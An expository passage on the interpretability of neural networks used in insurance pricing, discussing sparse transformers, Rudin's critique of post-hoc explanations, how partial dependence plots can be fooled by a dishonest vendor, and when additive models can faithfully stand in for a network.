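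Training can reduce the number of paths. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed every part that a given task did not need. One task was to end a piece of text in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining part was small enough to follow from beginning to end. It detects the opening mark, records whether it is single or double and, at the end of the text, finds that mark again and copies its type. Across their tasks, the remaining parts were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models of similar accuracy.

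People can use this account to answer a what-if question. If the opening quotation mark changes from single to double, the recorded type changes, and so does the closing mark. Sparse connections make the network readable for much the same reason that separate subnetworks make an additive model readable, since both leave an input few ways to reach the output. However, sparse models are less capable than ordinary ones of the same size and take a lot of compute to train, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping larger ones readable. They also explained only how the models do selected simple tasks.

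All of these works concern models of language or images, not pricing networks, so an insurer cannot assume that the units in its own network have clear functions. Even if they do, knowing this would be of little use to the insurer unless it could turn the knowledge into statements about premiums. Such knowledge is more useful for finding an unexpected mechanism, such as a unit that responds to a combination of region and car type that acts as a proxy for ethnic origin. For that purpose, an insurer may prefer a black-box network with well-labeled units to a plot that hides the pattern by averaging.

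AI agents can now read the labels, as they did for Tigges and colleagues, and summarize them for people. The summary would be an explanation produced after training, so the older question of whether such explanations are true of the model would apply to it too.

### Explaining an unconstrained network afterward

Rudin objects that a post-hoc explanation is wrong in some cases unless it matches the black box perfectly, in which case it is equivalent to the black box and nobody needs the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one customer in ten, and the person reading it usually can't tell which customers those are.

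Agreement between an explanation and a model isn't enough either, because the explanation can match the model's predictions for the wrong reasons. In Rudin's criminal justice example, a tool might predict arrests from age and criminal record without using race. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a second model could imitate the tool fairly well by using race. But the resulting explanation, that the tool flagged someone because they were Black, would be false.

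Averages can hide such errors. Suppose a network predicts 0.20 claims a year for young city drivers with powerful cars, who are 1% of customers, and 0.10 for everyone else. An explanation that predicts 0.10 for everybody is off by only 0.001 on average, so it would look excellent in a report. But it would miss half the predicted claims for those young drivers, who are the customers most likely to complain.

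The problem is worse when the modeler is dishonest. Laub and colleagues, citing Xin and colleagues (2025), point out that people can train a model so that post-hoc methods fail to detect its real logic. Partial dependence plots are easy to fool because they include predictions for drivers who could not exist, such as 18-year-olds with the best possible record. A vendor could build a model that charges real young drivers too much but gives low predictions for the impossible ones. The plot would correctly average the two and look harmless. An additive model leaves much less room for this trick, because the plot shows the same curve the model uses to set the price.

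The simplest defense of post-hoc explanation is that many explanations are exact. For example, an insurer can rerun its network without a customer's latest claim and see exactly how the prediction changes. But each result covers only one change for one customer. An actuary with a thousand such results still wouldn't know whether some other driver's prediction falls as that driver's record gets worse.

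A second reply is that Rudin's dilemma leaves out explanations that are true but incomplete. For example, a monotone network's prediction is guaranteed never to fall as the bonus-malus score worsens. This guarantee holds for every driver, but it can't replace the network because it can't be used to calculate any driver's premium. An explanation can be faithful about one property of a model without being equivalent to the model. The reply is sound, but it supports only particular statements about a network, not the claim that the network as a whole is interpretable.

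The remaining reply is that approximations are acceptable if someone knows how wrong they can be. An insurer can sometimes find this out. Nine inputs with ten values each have a billion combinations, and a computer making a million predictions a second would get through them in about 17 minutes. The insurer could fit an additive model to its network, compare the two for every possible driver and report the largest difference. If that were 1%, the additive model's curves would be a reliable account of the network, and it would hardly matter that the insurer drew them after training. Analysts also produce the table for a neural additive model's age curve after training, by running the finished network, and both accounts deserve trust because someone has checked them against every case.

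If an insurer can build an additive model whose prices differ from the network's by at most 1%, it has little reason to keep the network. It could charge the additive model's prices and would not have to explain the remaining difference. If it cannot build such a model, the network relies on something the additive curves leave out, and the insurer could not honestly present those curves as the explanation. Rudin's objection therefore largely holds for tables of meaningful inputs, even though an exact post-hoc explanation is possible in principle.

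This argument is weaker for photographs and long texts. Nobody can check every image, and often no readable model is accurate enough to replace the network. A partial explanation with known errors may be the best available, and it can still be useful, for example by revealing that a classifier relies on the background of a picture. But calling the network interpretable on that basis would lead people to trust the explanation more than they should.

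### The claim that survives

A model built from neural networks can be as interpretable as any other model with the same curves and surfaces, provided that each input affects the prediction through a few contributions that people can inspect completely and that the inputs are labeled accurately. The parameters inside the subnetworks are then no more of an obstacle than the coefficients of a spline.

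The Actuarial Neural Additive Model fitted to the Belgian policies comes close to meeting these conditions, though its heatmaps might miss something between sampled points. It would fail them if it included an unrestricted subnetwork for photographs. Monotone predictions or labeled neurons alone are not enough for an ordinary deep network to meet them.
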